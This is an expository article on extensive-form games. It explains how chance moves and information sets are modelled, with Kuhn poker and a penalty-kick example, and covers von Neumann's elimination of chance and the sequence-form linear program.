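# Chance as a Player: Nature Moves and Information Sets in Extensive-Form Games

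## What is an extensive-form game?

An extensive-form game is a mathematical description of a game as a tree of moves. The root is the start of play, each branch is something that can happen next, and each leaf is an ending, with a number for what each player wins or loses. "Extensive form" just means tree form (Farina, *Foundations of extensive-form games*, MIT lecture notes, 2024). Extensive-form games are part of game theory, the branch of mathematics about decisions whose results depend on what several people do, and they can describe auctions and negotiations as well as parlour games.

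A tree of the players' moves alone leaves out random events, such as a shuffle or a roll of dice, and the fact that players often have to move without knowing everything that has happened so far. The extensive form represents random events as moves by a *chance player*, or Nature, who moves with fixed, publicly known probabilities and has no stake in the result. It represents what players don't know with *information sets*, each of which groups positions that a player cannot tell apart when their turn comes.

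The mathematician Harold Kuhn (2003), in *Lectures on the Theory of Games*, uses "game" for the rules and "play" for one particular contest, so five contests of checkers are five plays of one game. An extensive-form tree describes a game in this sense, and each path from the root to a leaf is a play. Kuhn credits John von Neumann with posing the theory's central question in 1926: if several people play a given game, how must each of them play to get the best result for themselves?

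### Poker with three cards

The standard small example comes from *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, which Kuhn wrote around 1950. Real poker was far too complex for a complete analysis at the time, since a five-card hand alone can be dealt in 2,598,960 ways. Kuhn therefore used a three-card deck and two players. The original cards were 1, 2 and 3, but most later authors use a Jack, a Queen and a King, with the King highest.

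Each player puts in an ante of 1 and draws one card, which the opponent does not see. The third card stays out of play. Player 1 then either checks (stays in without adding money) or bets 1. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet, and then the higher card wins. If Player 1 checks, Player 2 can also check, which leads straight to a comparison of cards, or can bet, in which case Player 1 has to fold or call. The betting can therefore run in only five ways:

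| Betting | Payoff to Player 1 |
| --- | --- |
| check, check | +1 with the higher card, −1 with the lower |
| check, bet, fold | −1 |
| check, bet, call | +2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |
| bet, fold | +1 |
| bet, call | +2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |

Player 2's payoff is always the negative of Player 1's. A game is called *zero-sum* if the payoffs add up to zero at the end of every play, as they do in most parlour games.

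The root of the tree is a *chance node*, a node at which the chance player moves. It represents the deal and has six branches, one for each way of giving two different cards to two players. The branch QJ, for example, gives Player 1 the Queen and Player 2 the Jack. Each branch has probability 1/6 and leads to the same tree of betting, which has four decision nodes and five leaves. At the decision nodes, Player 1 checks or bets, Player 2 answers a check, Player 2 answers a bet, and Player 1 answers a bet that came after a check. The whole tree has 1 chance node, 24 decision nodes and 30 leaves.

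A *history* is the sequence of all moves from the root to a node, including the chance player's. In Kuhn poker, the history (QJ, check, bet) leads to the node where Player 1, holding the Queen, must respond to a bet. Since every node has exactly one history, authors often use "node" and "history" interchangeably. *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) starts from histories and derives the tree from them. It takes a set of sequences that also contains every initial part of each sequence, and adds a *player function*, which assigns to each unfinished history the player who moves next. In Kuhn poker, this function assigns the chance player to the empty history, Player 1 to (QJ), and Player 2 to (QJ, check). Wherever it assigns the chance player, the game must also specify a probability for each possible move.

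Player 1 never observes the full history, though. When Player 1 holds the Queen, the game could be at QJ or QK, so those two nodes form one information set, and whatever Player 1 decides applies at both. Each player sees their own card, which can be any of three, and acts in one of two betting situations, so each has six information sets. The twelve sets contain two nodes each, which accounts for all 24 decision nodes.

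That is nearly the whole definition, and research papers still use it. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) lists a tree of histories, an assignment of each unfinished history to a player or to chance, information sets, payoffs at the leaves, and a fixed probability distribution at each chance node. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) makes Nature player 0 and calls it "non-strategic".

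### Strategies and expected payoffs

A *pure strategy* fixes one action at every information set of a player. A player with six information sets and two actions at each has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Kuhn counted 64 for Player 2 but only 27 for Player 1, because a Player 1 who bets with a given card never gets a second turn with it, and Kuhn left out the instruction for that turn. This leaves three plans per card (bet, check then fold, check then call), and 3³ = 27. The usual definition is stricter, and Osborne and Rubinstein require a strategy to specify an action even after histories that the strategy itself rules out.

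Players who want to be unpredictable can choose randomly among their pure strategies, which is called a *mixed strategy*. A *behaviour strategy*, which gives a probability distribution over the available actions at each information set, is usually easier to work with. In Kuhn poker it consists of six numbers per player, such as the probability of betting with a Jack on the first turn. John Nash preferred this description for a three-person poker game in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), pointing out that two different mixed strategies can produce the same frequencies of action in every situation. Kuhn found that Player 1's optimal mixed strategies formed a five-dimensional set, while the corresponding behaviour strategies formed a family with a single free parameter.

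Once every player has a strategy, each leaf has a definite probability, the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the way to it. Suppose that Player 1 always checks a Queen and calls a bet with it one time in three, and that Player 2 bets a Jack one time in three after a check. Then play reaches the leaf (QJ, check, bet, call) with probability 1/6 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/54, where the 1/6 is the chance player's share. The payoff there is +2 to Player 1. Multiplying payoff by probability at every leaf and adding up gives the *expected payoff*:

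expected payoff to player i = Σ (probability of leaf z) × (payoff to player i at z), summed over all leaves z.

This is the average result over many plays, and it is what each player tries to maximise.

### Equilibrium, and the value of Kuhn poker

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives Player 1 the same expected payoff, called the *value* of the game. Player 1 can guarantee at least this much on average against any opponent, and Player 2 can keep Player 1 from averaging more.

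The value of Kuhn poker is −1/18 to Player 1. Player 2 has exactly one optimal strategy. With a King, Player 2 always bets or calls. With a Queen, Player 2 checks when possible and calls a bet one time in three. With a Jack, Player 2 folds to a bet and bluffs one time in three after a check. Player 1 can play optimally while betting a King on the first turn with any probability g between 0 and 1, and g determines the rest of the strategy. Player 1 bets a Jack with probability g/3. With a Queen, Player 1 always checks first and then calls a bet with probability (g + 1)/3. If Player 2 bets after Player 1 checks, Player 1 always folds a Jack and calls with a King.

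The arithmetic is easiest with g = 0, when Player 1 opens with a check whatever the card:

| Deal (Player 1, Player 2) | What follows the check | Average payoff to Player 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack, Queen | Player 2 checks | −1 |
| Jack, King | Player 2 bets, Player 1 folds | −1 |
| Queen, Jack | Player 2 bluffs 1/3 of the time, Player 1 calls 1/3 of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen, King | Player 2 bets, Player 1 calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
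| King, Jack | Player 2 bluffs 1/3 of the time, Player 1 always calls | +4/3 |
| King, Queen | Player 2 checks | +1 |

The six averages add up to −1/3, and since each deal has probability 1/6 the expected payoff is −1/18.

The fractions of one third keep the opponent from profiting. When Player 1 holds a Queen and faces a bet, the bet comes from a Jack one time in four, because Player 2 bets every King and a third of the Jacks. Calling therefore yields 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1 on average, the same as folding. If Player 2 bluffed more often, Player 1 would do better by always calling, and if Player 2 bluffed less often, by always folding. Similarly, Player 1 calls just often enough that Player 2 loses 1 on average with a Jack, whether or not Player 2 bluffs.

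The game is slightly bad for Player 1. Kuhn suggested that this is because Player 1 has to take the initiative, but he also noted that the initiative seems to help in one of von Neumann's poker models. The value of the game also depends on the stakes, and it rises to 0 if the bet is exactly twice the ante.

### Chance and hidden information are separate things

Poker has both a random deal and concealed cards, which makes it easy to run the two together. Other games have one without the other. OpenSpiel's *Available games*, the catalogue of a software library for research on game-playing programs, labels each of its games by whether it is deterministic and by whether players have perfect information. *Perfect information* means that a player about to move always knows everything that has happened, so that every information set contains a single node. Four familiar games fill the four combinations:

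| | Perfect information | Imperfect information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No chance moves | chess | Battleship |
| Chance moves | backgammon | Kuhn poker |

In backgammon the dice are random, but both players see every roll and the whole board. In Battleship nothing is random, but each player has to guess where the opponent put the ships. Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces, also has hidden information and no randomness.

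A game tree represents randomness with chance nodes and hidden information with information sets that contain more than one node, so one can be changed without changing the other. Suppose the dealer in Kuhn poker turns both cards face up. The tree still has its chance node with six branches of probability 1/6, and the 30 leaves keep their payoffs, but each of the 24 decision nodes is now its own information set. Like backgammon, the game now has chance moves and perfect information. Its solution also changes. The player with the lower card folds to any bet, so the player with the higher card wins only the ante. Player 1 holds the higher card in three of the six deals, so the value of the game to player 1 is 0 instead of −1/18.

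Without hidden cards, bluffing disappears. More generally, Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every finite game with perfect information has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. One finds it by starting at the last decisions before the leaves, picking the best move at each, and working back towards the root. It follows that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The result still holds with dice (they leave that proof as an exercise), because at a chance node one averages over the branches and continues. So a backgammon player has no need to play unpredictably, even though the rolls are random.

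Hidden information can make randomising necessary. In Kuhn poker, Player 2's only optimal strategy involves randomising when the ante and bet are equal. But when the bet is twice the ante, Kuhn found an equilibrium without randomising, in which Player 1 always checks and then calls only with a King, and Player 2 bets or calls only with a King.

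## How is a random event turned into a player's move?

The deal in Kuhn poker happens before either player acts, so it fits easily at the root of the tree. Other random events come in the middle of play, and their odds depend on what the players have just done. Take a penalty kick in football. The kicker aims left or right, and at the same moment the goalkeeper dives left or right (both from the kicker's point of view). The shot then ends in a goal, a save or a miss. Suppose, with made-up odds that keep the arithmetic simple, that the chances are these:

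| Kicker | Goalkeeper | Goal | Save | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | left | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| left | right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| right | left | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| right | right | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

One option is to leave the randomness in the table. If w is the current state and a is the pair of choices, a *stochastic transition* T(w, a) gives a probability to each possible next state, so each row above is one value of T. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error, usually write randomness this way.

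Game theorists usually add a chance node instead. After both players have chosen, play reaches a node where the chance player picks goal, save or miss. Each of these moves leads to exactly one next state, so the only randomness is in which move the chance player picks.

### From a table of odds to a chance node

Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, give a general recipe for getting from the table to the tree. They start from a *factored-observation stochastic game* (FOSG), a model in which a world changes state through stochastic transitions and the players receive some public and some private information after each change. In a FOSG several players may act at once, which a game tree does not allow, so the recipe has to spread out the players' choices as well as the randomness:

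1. The first player chooses. Play moves to an intermediate state that records the choice. Nobody receives a payoff or learns what the choice was.
2. The next player chooses, and so on through everyone who acts in the original state. Since nobody has learned the earlier choices, the intermediate states that differ only in those choices belong to the same information set.
3. When everyone has chosen, play is at a chance node. There is one such node for each combination a of choices. Its branches are the possible next states, with the probabilities T(w, a).
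4. The chance move takes play to the next state. The payoffs and observations of the original transition arise only now.

People playing at a table use the same method when they can't all move at once. One player writes a move on a slip of paper and leaves it face down until the others have written theirs.

Kovařík and colleagues call a game *serial* if, in every unfinished state, either exactly one player acts and their action determines the next state, or nobody acts and the next state is random. The second kind of state is a chance node. They prove that the recipe turns every FOSG into a serial game, and that the result is unique apart from the order in which the players take their turns.

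For the penalty kick, one state becomes seven nodes. The kicker has one node, and the goalkeeper has two, one for each aim, in a single information set. The other four are chance nodes, one for each row of the table. Each chance node has three branches, and the twelve branches carry the table's twelve probabilities. They lead to twelve separate nodes (four goals, four saves and four misses) because a tree gives every history its own node.

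The count grows quickly with the number of players. If n players have k actions each, one state becomes 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ nodes, of which the last kⁿ are chance nodes. With five players and three actions each, the total is 364 nodes. The order of turns can also change the count, though not the outcomes. If one player has two actions and the other has ten, the conversion gives 23 nodes when the player with two actions goes first and 31 when the other does.

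### Folding chance back in

The conversion can also be reversed by deleting the chance node and attaching its probabilities to the move that led there. In the penalty tree, this leaves the kicker's node and the goalkeeper's two nodes, and the goalkeeper's dive now has a random result. After a shot to the left, for example, diving right leads to a goal with probability 0.8. Since the goalkeeper can't see the kicker's choice, the two turns can then be merged into one simultaneous choice, which restores the original table.

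Multiplying the probabilities along each path merges two consecutive chance nodes into one. If several chance branches lead to the same state, their probabilities add. For example, if a shot goes over the bar with probability 0.06 and hits the post with probability 0.04, and both lead to the same "miss" state, the merged transition has a single miss with probability 0.1. This works only if nothing later in the game depends on which kind of miss occurred. If the ball stays in play after hitting the post, or if the players see different things in the two cases, the two results have to be different states.

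A deal at the start of the game follows no earlier move, so a FOSG begins in a state where no player acts, and the deal is the transition out of that state. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that a chance player can be added to a FOSG without loss of generality, because its moves can always be represented in the transition function T instead.

### Why both versions are the same game

Two descriptions of a game are equivalent for the players if each player has the same strategies available in both, and if every combination of strategies gives the same distribution over outcomes. Suppose that the kicker aims left half the time and the goalkeeper dives left two times in three. In 60 penalties, the average numbers are:

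| Kicker | Goalkeeper | Penalties | Goals | Saves | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | left | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| left | right | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| right | left | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| right | right | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| | total | 60 | 36 | 15 | 9 |

Nothing in this calculation depends on which version of the game one has in mind. With a stochastic transition, the probability of a shot to the left, a dive to the right and a goal is

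(probability that the kicker aims left) × (probability that the goalkeeper dives right) × T(w, (left, right))(goal) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 0.8.

In the tree, the probability of the path (left, right, goal) has the same three factors, one for each edge. The same holds for the other eleven paths and for any other pair of strategies. In a longer game, the argument repeats at every state, because both versions reach the next state with the same probability and the players know the same things there.

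The argument depends on the information set, which requires the goalkeeper to act the same way at both nodes. The goalkeeper therefore dives right with probability 1/3 after either aim. If the two nodes were separate information sets, the tree would describe a different game, in which the goalkeeper sees the shot before diving. In the original game, it is an equilibrium for the kicker to aim each way half the time and the goalkeeper to dive left two-thirds of the time, which produces a goal 60% of the time. A goalkeeper who could see the aim would always dive to the correct side, and the kicker's best option would be to aim left every time and score 50% of the time.

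It doesn't matter to the goalkeeper whether the kicker has already chosen or is still choosing, as long as the goalkeeper learns nothing about the choice. But the conversion adds an order in time that the original game lacked, and a plain game tree is poor at recording when each player learned what.

### A player with nothing to win

The chance player has moves, like any other player, but it has no payoff, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't apply to it.

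Suppose the dealer in Kuhn poker were an ordinary player who receives 0 at every leaf. This dealer could never gain by dealing differently, so any way of dealing could be part of an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the dealer would always give Player 1 the King and Player 2 the Queen, and Player 1 would win the ante each time, while in another the cards would be swapped and Player 1 would lose it each time. The game would no longer have a single value of −1/18. Giving the dealer something to win would not help, because three players would then have a stake in the outcome, and the result that every equilibrium has the same value covers only two-player zero-sum games.

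The rules of the game fix the chance player's probabilities in advance. These probabilities can depend on earlier moves but not on the players' strategies. In the penalty table, for example, each row has different odds. A dealer who stacked the deck because Player 2 bluffs a lot would not be a chance player.

The probabilities are also public. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, by Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, includes this in its definition of the chance player. Without shared probabilities, two players could compute different expected payoffs from the same strategies, and it would be unclear what counts as a best reply. The players need not know what the chance player did, though.

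Kovařík and colleagues let the chance player receive observations like everyone else. This is harmless because chance's policy stays the same whatever strategies the other players adopt. One could equally say that nobody moves at a chance node, as Kovařík and colleagues do when they define a serial game. Calling chance a player is mostly a bookkeeping convention that assigns exactly one player to every non-terminal node in the tree.

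### Kuhn's definition and later ones

Giving chance its own set of nodes in the game tree goes back at least to Kuhn's *Extensive games and the problem of information* (1953). For a game with n players, Kuhn divided the non-terminal nodes into n + 1 sets, P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ. The nodes in P₀ are *chance moves*, and those in each other set Pᵢ are the *personal moves* of player i. Each chance move forms its own information set and has a probability distribution that gives every branch a positive probability. Each play ends with n payoffs, one for each player and none for chance.

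Later definitions are close to this one. Etessami, in *Games in Extensive Form*, still divides the nodes into n + 1 sets and gives each node in set 0 a probability distribution. Many others, including Osborne and Rubinstein, use a player function instead. Kovařík and colleagues do the same in what they call the classical definition, writing the chance player as c and its probabilities at a history h as π_c(h). *Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) uses a set of players "and possibly Nature". A player function and a division into sets carry the same information, so these differences are only in notation.

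The definitions differ in some details, none of which change what the players can do or expect to win. Etessami allows a chance branch to have probability zero, so the tree may contain branches that no play ever takes. Kuhn ruled this out, which means the players can reach any node if they choose suitable strategies. Etessami also gives information sets only to the real players, while Farina and colleagues divide the chance player's nodes into information sets too, which makes chance look even more like an ordinary player.

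Chance nodes also appear in models that allow stochastic transitions. *Student of Games* (2023), which presents a single learning algorithm for games with perfect and imperfect information, uses the FOSG model but treats a die roll as a chance node with a fixed distribution.

### Whose probability is it?

The probability that play arrives at a given history is its *reach probability*. As long as every move on the path belongs either to one player or to chance, one can sort the factors by owner:

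P(h) = P_c(h) × P₁(h) × P₂(h) × … × Pₙ(h)

Here P_c(h) is the product of the probabilities of the chance moves in h, and Pᵢ(h) is the product of the probabilities of player i's moves in h. If chance or a player has no moves in h, the corresponding factor is 1. The formula holds because multiplication doesn't depend on order.

The probability of reaching the Kuhn poker leaf (QJ, check, bet, call), found earlier to be 1/54, is the product of 1/6 from the chance player, 1 × 1/3 from Player 1 and 1/3 from Player 2.

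If everyone follows a pure strategy, each player's factor is either 0 or 1, so the probability of any play that can occur equals the chance player's factor. Etessami introduces the probability of a play in this way, and points out that expected payoffs are needed even though no player randomises, because the game itself contains randomness.

The factorisation only works if the players randomise independently of one another, and it is only useful because the chance player's policy is fixed. P_c(h) is then a constant for each leaf, so it can be computed once and reused whatever strategies the players try. When Player 1 switches strategies, only P₁ changes.

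Farina and colleagues use the separation to simplify the expected payoff in a two-player game. Written out, it is a sum over leaves z:

expected payoff = Σ u(z) × P₁(z) × P₂(z) × P_c(z),

where u(z) is the payoff at z. This has three strategies in it, one for each player and one for chance. Because the chance player's strategy never changes, its factor can join the payoff, and the sum becomes xᵀAy. The vectors x and y hold the two players' factors, and the matrix A holds payoffs already multiplied by P_c. In Kuhn poker, the entry of A for "Player 1 checks a Queen, then calls" against "Player 2 bets a Jack after a check" covers a single leaf, and its value is 1/6 × 2 = 1/3. If Player 2's strategy stays fixed, Player 1's expected payoff is a linear function of x, which is much easier to maximise than the game tree suggests. (Averaging chance out of the game altogether would be a further step,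 with costs of its own.)

The factors also make it easy to work out what a player should believe. For example, the earlier result that a bet against Player 1's Queen comes from a Jack one time in four follows from the reach probabilities of two histories:

- (QJ, check, bet) has reach probability 1/6 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/18.
- (QK, check, bet) has reach probability 1/6 × 1 × 1 = 3/18.

Player 1's own factor is the same in both lines and cancels out. This always happens in games with perfect recall, in which players never forget their own earlier moves, because all the histories in an information set contain the same moves by its owner. So a player's beliefs depend on the chance player's policy and the opponents' strategies, but not on the probability of the player's own earlier moves. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the algorithm behind many poker programs, also leaves out the player's own factor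 when it weights its calculations.

Another advantage of treating chance events as moves is that a history determines the state. In the penalty game with a stochastic transition, the players' choices (left, right) can lead to a goal, a save or a miss, so a history in a FOSG has to include the states as well as the actions. In the tree, the history (left, right, goal) includes the chance move, so the state follows from the moves and the rules.

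### Chance nodes in software

OpenSpiel represents randomness in both ways, but not equally well. According to OpenSpiel's *open_spiel Documentation* (2026), most games have an explicit chance player with its own ID number. The library deals one card per move, so the deal in Kuhn poker takes two moves. At the root, the chance player has three moves, each with probability 1/3. Each leads to another chance node with two moves, each with probability 1/2. The tree has four chance nodes instead of one, but each of the six deals still has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

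A program can look up the possible moves and their probabilities at any chance node. In Leduc poker, a slightly larger test game with a deck of six cards, OpenSpiel returns six moves for the first player's card, each with probability 1/6. If card 0 is dealt, it then returns the five remaining cards, each with probability 1/5. The probabilities depend on the history, as they may at any chance node.

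A program can play through a game with a short loop. At each step, it checks whether the current node is a chance node. If so, it gets the list of possible moves and their probabilities, draws a move according to those probabilities and applies it. If not, it picks an action for the player whose turn it is and applies that with the same command. An algorithm that needs exact expected payoffs can instead follow every move on the list and weight each result by its probability.

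The library can also do the first half of the conversion automatically. One of its functions loads a simultaneous-move game as an equivalent turn-based game, in which n simultaneous choices become n turns. Gambit, another game theory package, also treats chance as a player and lets a program check whether a given player is the chance player.

The alternative is implicit randomness, which OpenSpiel supports only partially. The game's own code draws the random number while it applies a move, then returns the new state. This is a stochastic transition whose possible outcomes and probabilities are hidden in the code. A program can still play the game, since it needs only one outcome at each step. A method that follows every branch needs all the outcomes and their probabilities, so it can't run on such a game without further information.

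## Why not average chance away at the start?

In the penalty kick, nobody acts after the chance move. If the players care only about whether there is a goal, one can count a goal as 1 and anything else as 0, and replace each chance node with the probability of a goal:

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kicker aims left | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Kicker aims right | 0.7 | 0.4 |

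Averaging reduces the tree's twelve leaves to four numbers without changing the equilibrium, which still produces a goal 60% of the time. Averaging looks harder in poker, because the chance move comes first and the players act on what they see of it. John von Neumann showed in the 1920s that it works there too, although the resulting table can be enormous.

### Von Neumann's elimination of chance

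The argument comes from von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), which appeared in English in 1959 as *On the Theory of Games of Strategy*. Von Neumann wanted a definition of a game broad enough for roulette, chess, baccarat and bridge. As Kjeldsen (2001) explains in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, it consists of z chance events and s free choices. The rules fix the possible results of each, the probabilities of the chance events, who makes each choice, and which earlier results that player knows at the time. A function fₘ gives player m's gain from all z + s results, and the gains add up to zero. Von Neumann then simplified the game in four steps:

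1. Each player chooses a *strategy* before play begins. This is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation the player might face, including everything they might learn about the chance events. The s choices become n choices, one per player, and each player makes theirs without knowing the other plans or any result of chance.
2. Since nobody learns anything about chance before choosing a plan, it doesn't matter when the chance events happen. All z of them merge into one event H. An outcome of H is a list with one result for each original event, and its probability is the product of the separate probabilities.
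3. If β_ν is the probability of outcome ν of H, and the players have chosen plans u₁, …, uₙ, then player m's expected gain is gₘ(u₁, …, uₙ) = Σ β_ν fₘ(ν, u₁, …, uₙ), summed over all outcomes ν.
4. The expected gains g replace the actual gains f, and H disappears from the game.

Step 2 is like having a friend roll the dice for a whole backgammon game in advance and seal each roll in an envelope until it is needed. The players are still playing backgammon, as long as nobody opens an envelope early.

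In Kuhn poker, H is the deal. The penalty kick needs an extra step, because von Neumann's chance events have fixed odds and the odds of a goal depend on what the players do. One can use four chance events, one for each row of the table of odds, and let the players' choices determine which event's outcome sets the payoff. H then has 3⁴ = 81 outcomes, but averaging over them gives the same four numbers as before.

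Averaging over chance leaves the *normal form* (or strategic form), a table of expected payoffs for every combination of the players' complete plans. For two players, the rows are one player's plans and the columns are the other's. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which he proved for tables of this kind, shows that every two-player zero-sum game has a value.

A small corner of the Kuhn poker table already contains the solution. Suppose that Player 1 always checks first, then folds a Jack and calls with a King, so that the only open question is whether to call with a Queen. Suppose also that after a check Player 2 bets a King and checks a Queen, so that the only open question is whether to bluff with a Jack. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

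| | Player 2 bluffs with a Jack | Player 2 doesn't bluff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 calls with a Queen | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| Player 1 folds a Queen | −1/6 | 0 |

The top left entry is the average of −1, −1, +2, −2, +2 and +1 over the six deals. If Player 1 calls one time in three and Player 2 bluffs one time in three, the expected payoff is −1/18, the value of the whole game. Player 2's plans must also include the right responses to a bet, or Player 1 could gain by betting. The names of the plans still mention the cards, but the table no longer shows the deal.

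### What the numbers have to mean

In a Caltech article for general readers, the mathematician Bohnenblust imagined all of a player's strategies written into a "formidable tome", one to a page. Each player tells an umpire a page number, and the umpire plays out the game, still shuffling cards or spinning a wheel where the game calls for it. Bohnenblust then removes this step by replacing chance outcomes with their expected value. If a die pays 2 dollars on a 1 or a 2 and 5 dollars on anything else, its expected value is 2 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 4 dollars, so the umpire can skip the roll and pay 4 dollars.

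Swapping the die for 4 dollars is fair only for someone who cares about the average payoff. A gambler who needs 5 dollars for the bus home would much rather have the die. Bohnenblust therefore assumes that each payoff is a *utility*, a number that measures the player's true interest in the outcome, and that players want to maximize its expected value. For how to construct such numbers, he cites von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. If the gambler cares only about getting home, at least 5 dollars has utility 1 and anything less has utility 0, so the die has an expected utility of 2/3 and the 4 dollars have a utility of 0.

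Calculating an expected payoff from the game tree requires the same assumption. But the tree keeps the separate outcomes at its leaves, so one can still convert dollars into utilities later. This conversion is impossible after averaging, because a payoff of 4 could come from Bohnenblust's die, a sure 4 dollars or a coin flip for 8 dollars.

Averaging also changes what a guarantee means. In a game without chance moves, as Bohnenblust points out, a player who commits to one plan is certain to get at least the smallest payoff in that plan's row. With chance moves, the entries are averages, so the player is certain only of an average. In Kuhn poker, Player 2 can guarantee an expected gain of 1/18 and still lose 2 on the next hand.

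### The size of the table

Each player has 64 complete plans in Kuhn poker, so the full table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The *reduced normal form* uses only Kuhn's 27 plans for Player 1, which leave out irrelevant instructions, so it has 27 × 64 = 1,728 entries. The tree has 30 leaves.

The number of Player 2's plans stays at 64. Player 2 may hold any of three cards and face either a check or a bet, and nothing Player 2 does can rule out any of these six situations. Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, calls information sets like these *parallel*. They make the table grow so quickly because a plan needs an instruction for each of them, and the numbers of options multiply. A chance move easily creates parallel information sets when a player sees its result.

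With a deck of thirteen different cards and otherwise the same rules, the game tree has 13 × 12 = 156 deals and 780 leaves, which a computer can handle easily. Player 1 has 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, reduced plans, and Player 2 has 4¹³, or about 67 million, so the table would have about 107 trillion entries.

So averaging chance away takes little work when nobody acts on the result, as with the penalty, and a lot when somebody does. Behaviour strategies avoid the long list of plans, but von Stengel points out in his lecture slides, *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, that the expected payoff then contains products of a player's own probabilities, such as the probability of checking a Queen times the probability of calling with it afterwards. The payoff is therefore no longer a linear function of the probabilities the player chooses.

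Suppose one strategy for Player 1 always checks a Queen and then calls a bet, while another always bets a Queen and would fold at the second decision if it came up. If Player 2 bets after every check, the first strategy always leads Player 1 to call and the second never does, so choosing between them with equal probability leads to a call half the time. Averaging their probabilities at each decision instead gives a strategy that checks half the time and then calls half the time, so Player 1 calls only a quarter of the time.

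### Sequences instead of plans

The *sequence form* avoids both problems. A *sequence* is the list of a player's own moves on the way to some point in the game. Player 1's sequences with a Queen are "check", "bet", "check, fold" and "check, call". There are four more for each of the other cards, and the empty sequence ∅, for having made no move yet, brings the total to 13. Player 2 also has 13: the empty sequence and, for each card, "check" and "bet" after a check and "fold" and "call" after a bet.

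A *realisation plan* gives each sequence a number x, the probability that the player makes all the moves in it when given the chance. It has to satisfy a few simple equations. For Player 1 and the Queen, they are

x(∅) = 1

x(check) + x(bet) = x(∅)

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check)

The Jack and the King each have their own versions of the last two equations. That makes seven equations, one for the empty sequence and one for each information set. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy them describe a possible way to play. Dividing each sequence's number by the number for the sequence it extends gives the behaviour strategy. If x(check) = 1 and x(check, call) = 1/3, Player 1 calls one time in three after checking. If x(check) = 0, the second decision never arises and any probability will do there.

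The two Player 1s from the earlier example now average correctly. One has x(check) = x(check, call) = 1 and the other has 0 for both, so both weights average to 1/2. The averaged player checks half the time and always calls after checking. The method works only in games with perfect recall.

The deal probabilities do not appear in these equations. Player 1 has x(check) + x(bet) = 1 for each card, so the values for all three cards add up to 3 rather than 1. The chance player's probability of dealing the Queen is already included in the matrix A of the expected payoff xᵀAy. A has a row for each of Player 1's sequences and a column for each of Player 2's, and the entry is zero for any pair of sequences that doesn't lead to a leaf.

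In Kuhn poker, the part of A for Player 1's Queen against Player 2's Jack is:

| Player 1 (Queen) | Player 2 (Jack): check | bet | fold | call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| check | +1/6 | | | |
| bet | | | +1/6 | +1/3 |
| check, fold | | −1/6 | | |
| check, call | | +1/3 | | |

The matrix has six blocks like this, one for each deal, with five entries each. It is 13 by 13 and has 30 non-zero entries, one for each leaf of the tree. Each entry is a payoff of ±1 or ±2 times 1/6.

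If several leaves share the same pair of sequences, their contributions add up. In the penalty kick, "left" for the kicker and "right" for the goalkeeper lead to three leaves, whose contributions sum to 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8. The sequence form of that game therefore contains the table at the beginning of this section. The deal in Kuhn poker can't be merged this way because the players see their cards before they move, so a check with a Queen and a check with a King are different sequences.

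### The linear program

A *linear program* is a problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints, and good software can solve very large ones. Von Stengel builds one for two-player zero-sum games from the matrix A and the equations for realisation plans.

Suppose first that Player 2 has chosen a realisation plan y. Player 1 can then find the best reply by working backwards. For each of Player 1's sequences, the vector Ay gives the expected payoff from the leaves where play ends after that sequence. A move is worth its entry in Ay plus the value of any decisions Player 1 might face next, and an information set is worth as much as its best move.

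Against Player 2's optimal strategy, the sums for Player 1's first decision are as follows. They already include the probability of the deal, so dividing by 1/3 gives the average for a hand with that card.

| Player 1's card | Check | Bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Queen | −1/9 | −1/6 |
| King | 7/18 | 7/18 |

Adding the best number in each row gives −1/3 − 1/9 + 7/18 = −1/18. The ties also explain why Player 1 has some freedom in how often to bet a Jack or a King but must always check a Queen.

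"As much as its best move" is a maximum, which is not linear. The linear program gets the same result with inequalities. It has a variable u for each of Player 1's information sets, which must be at least as large as the worth of every move there, and a variable u₀ for the start of the game, which must be at least the sum of the values of Player 1's possible first decisions. Making u₀ as small as possible pushes it down to Player 1's best-reply payoff. Since y also appears only linearly, Player 2 can choose it at the same time:

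minimise u₀, subject to Eᵀu − Ay ≥ 0, Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

Here E contains the coefficients of the equations for Player 1's realisation plans, and Fy = f is the corresponding set of equations for Player 2. The solution y is an optimal strategy for Player 2, and u₀ is the value of the game. The dual of this program gives Player 1's optimal strategy.

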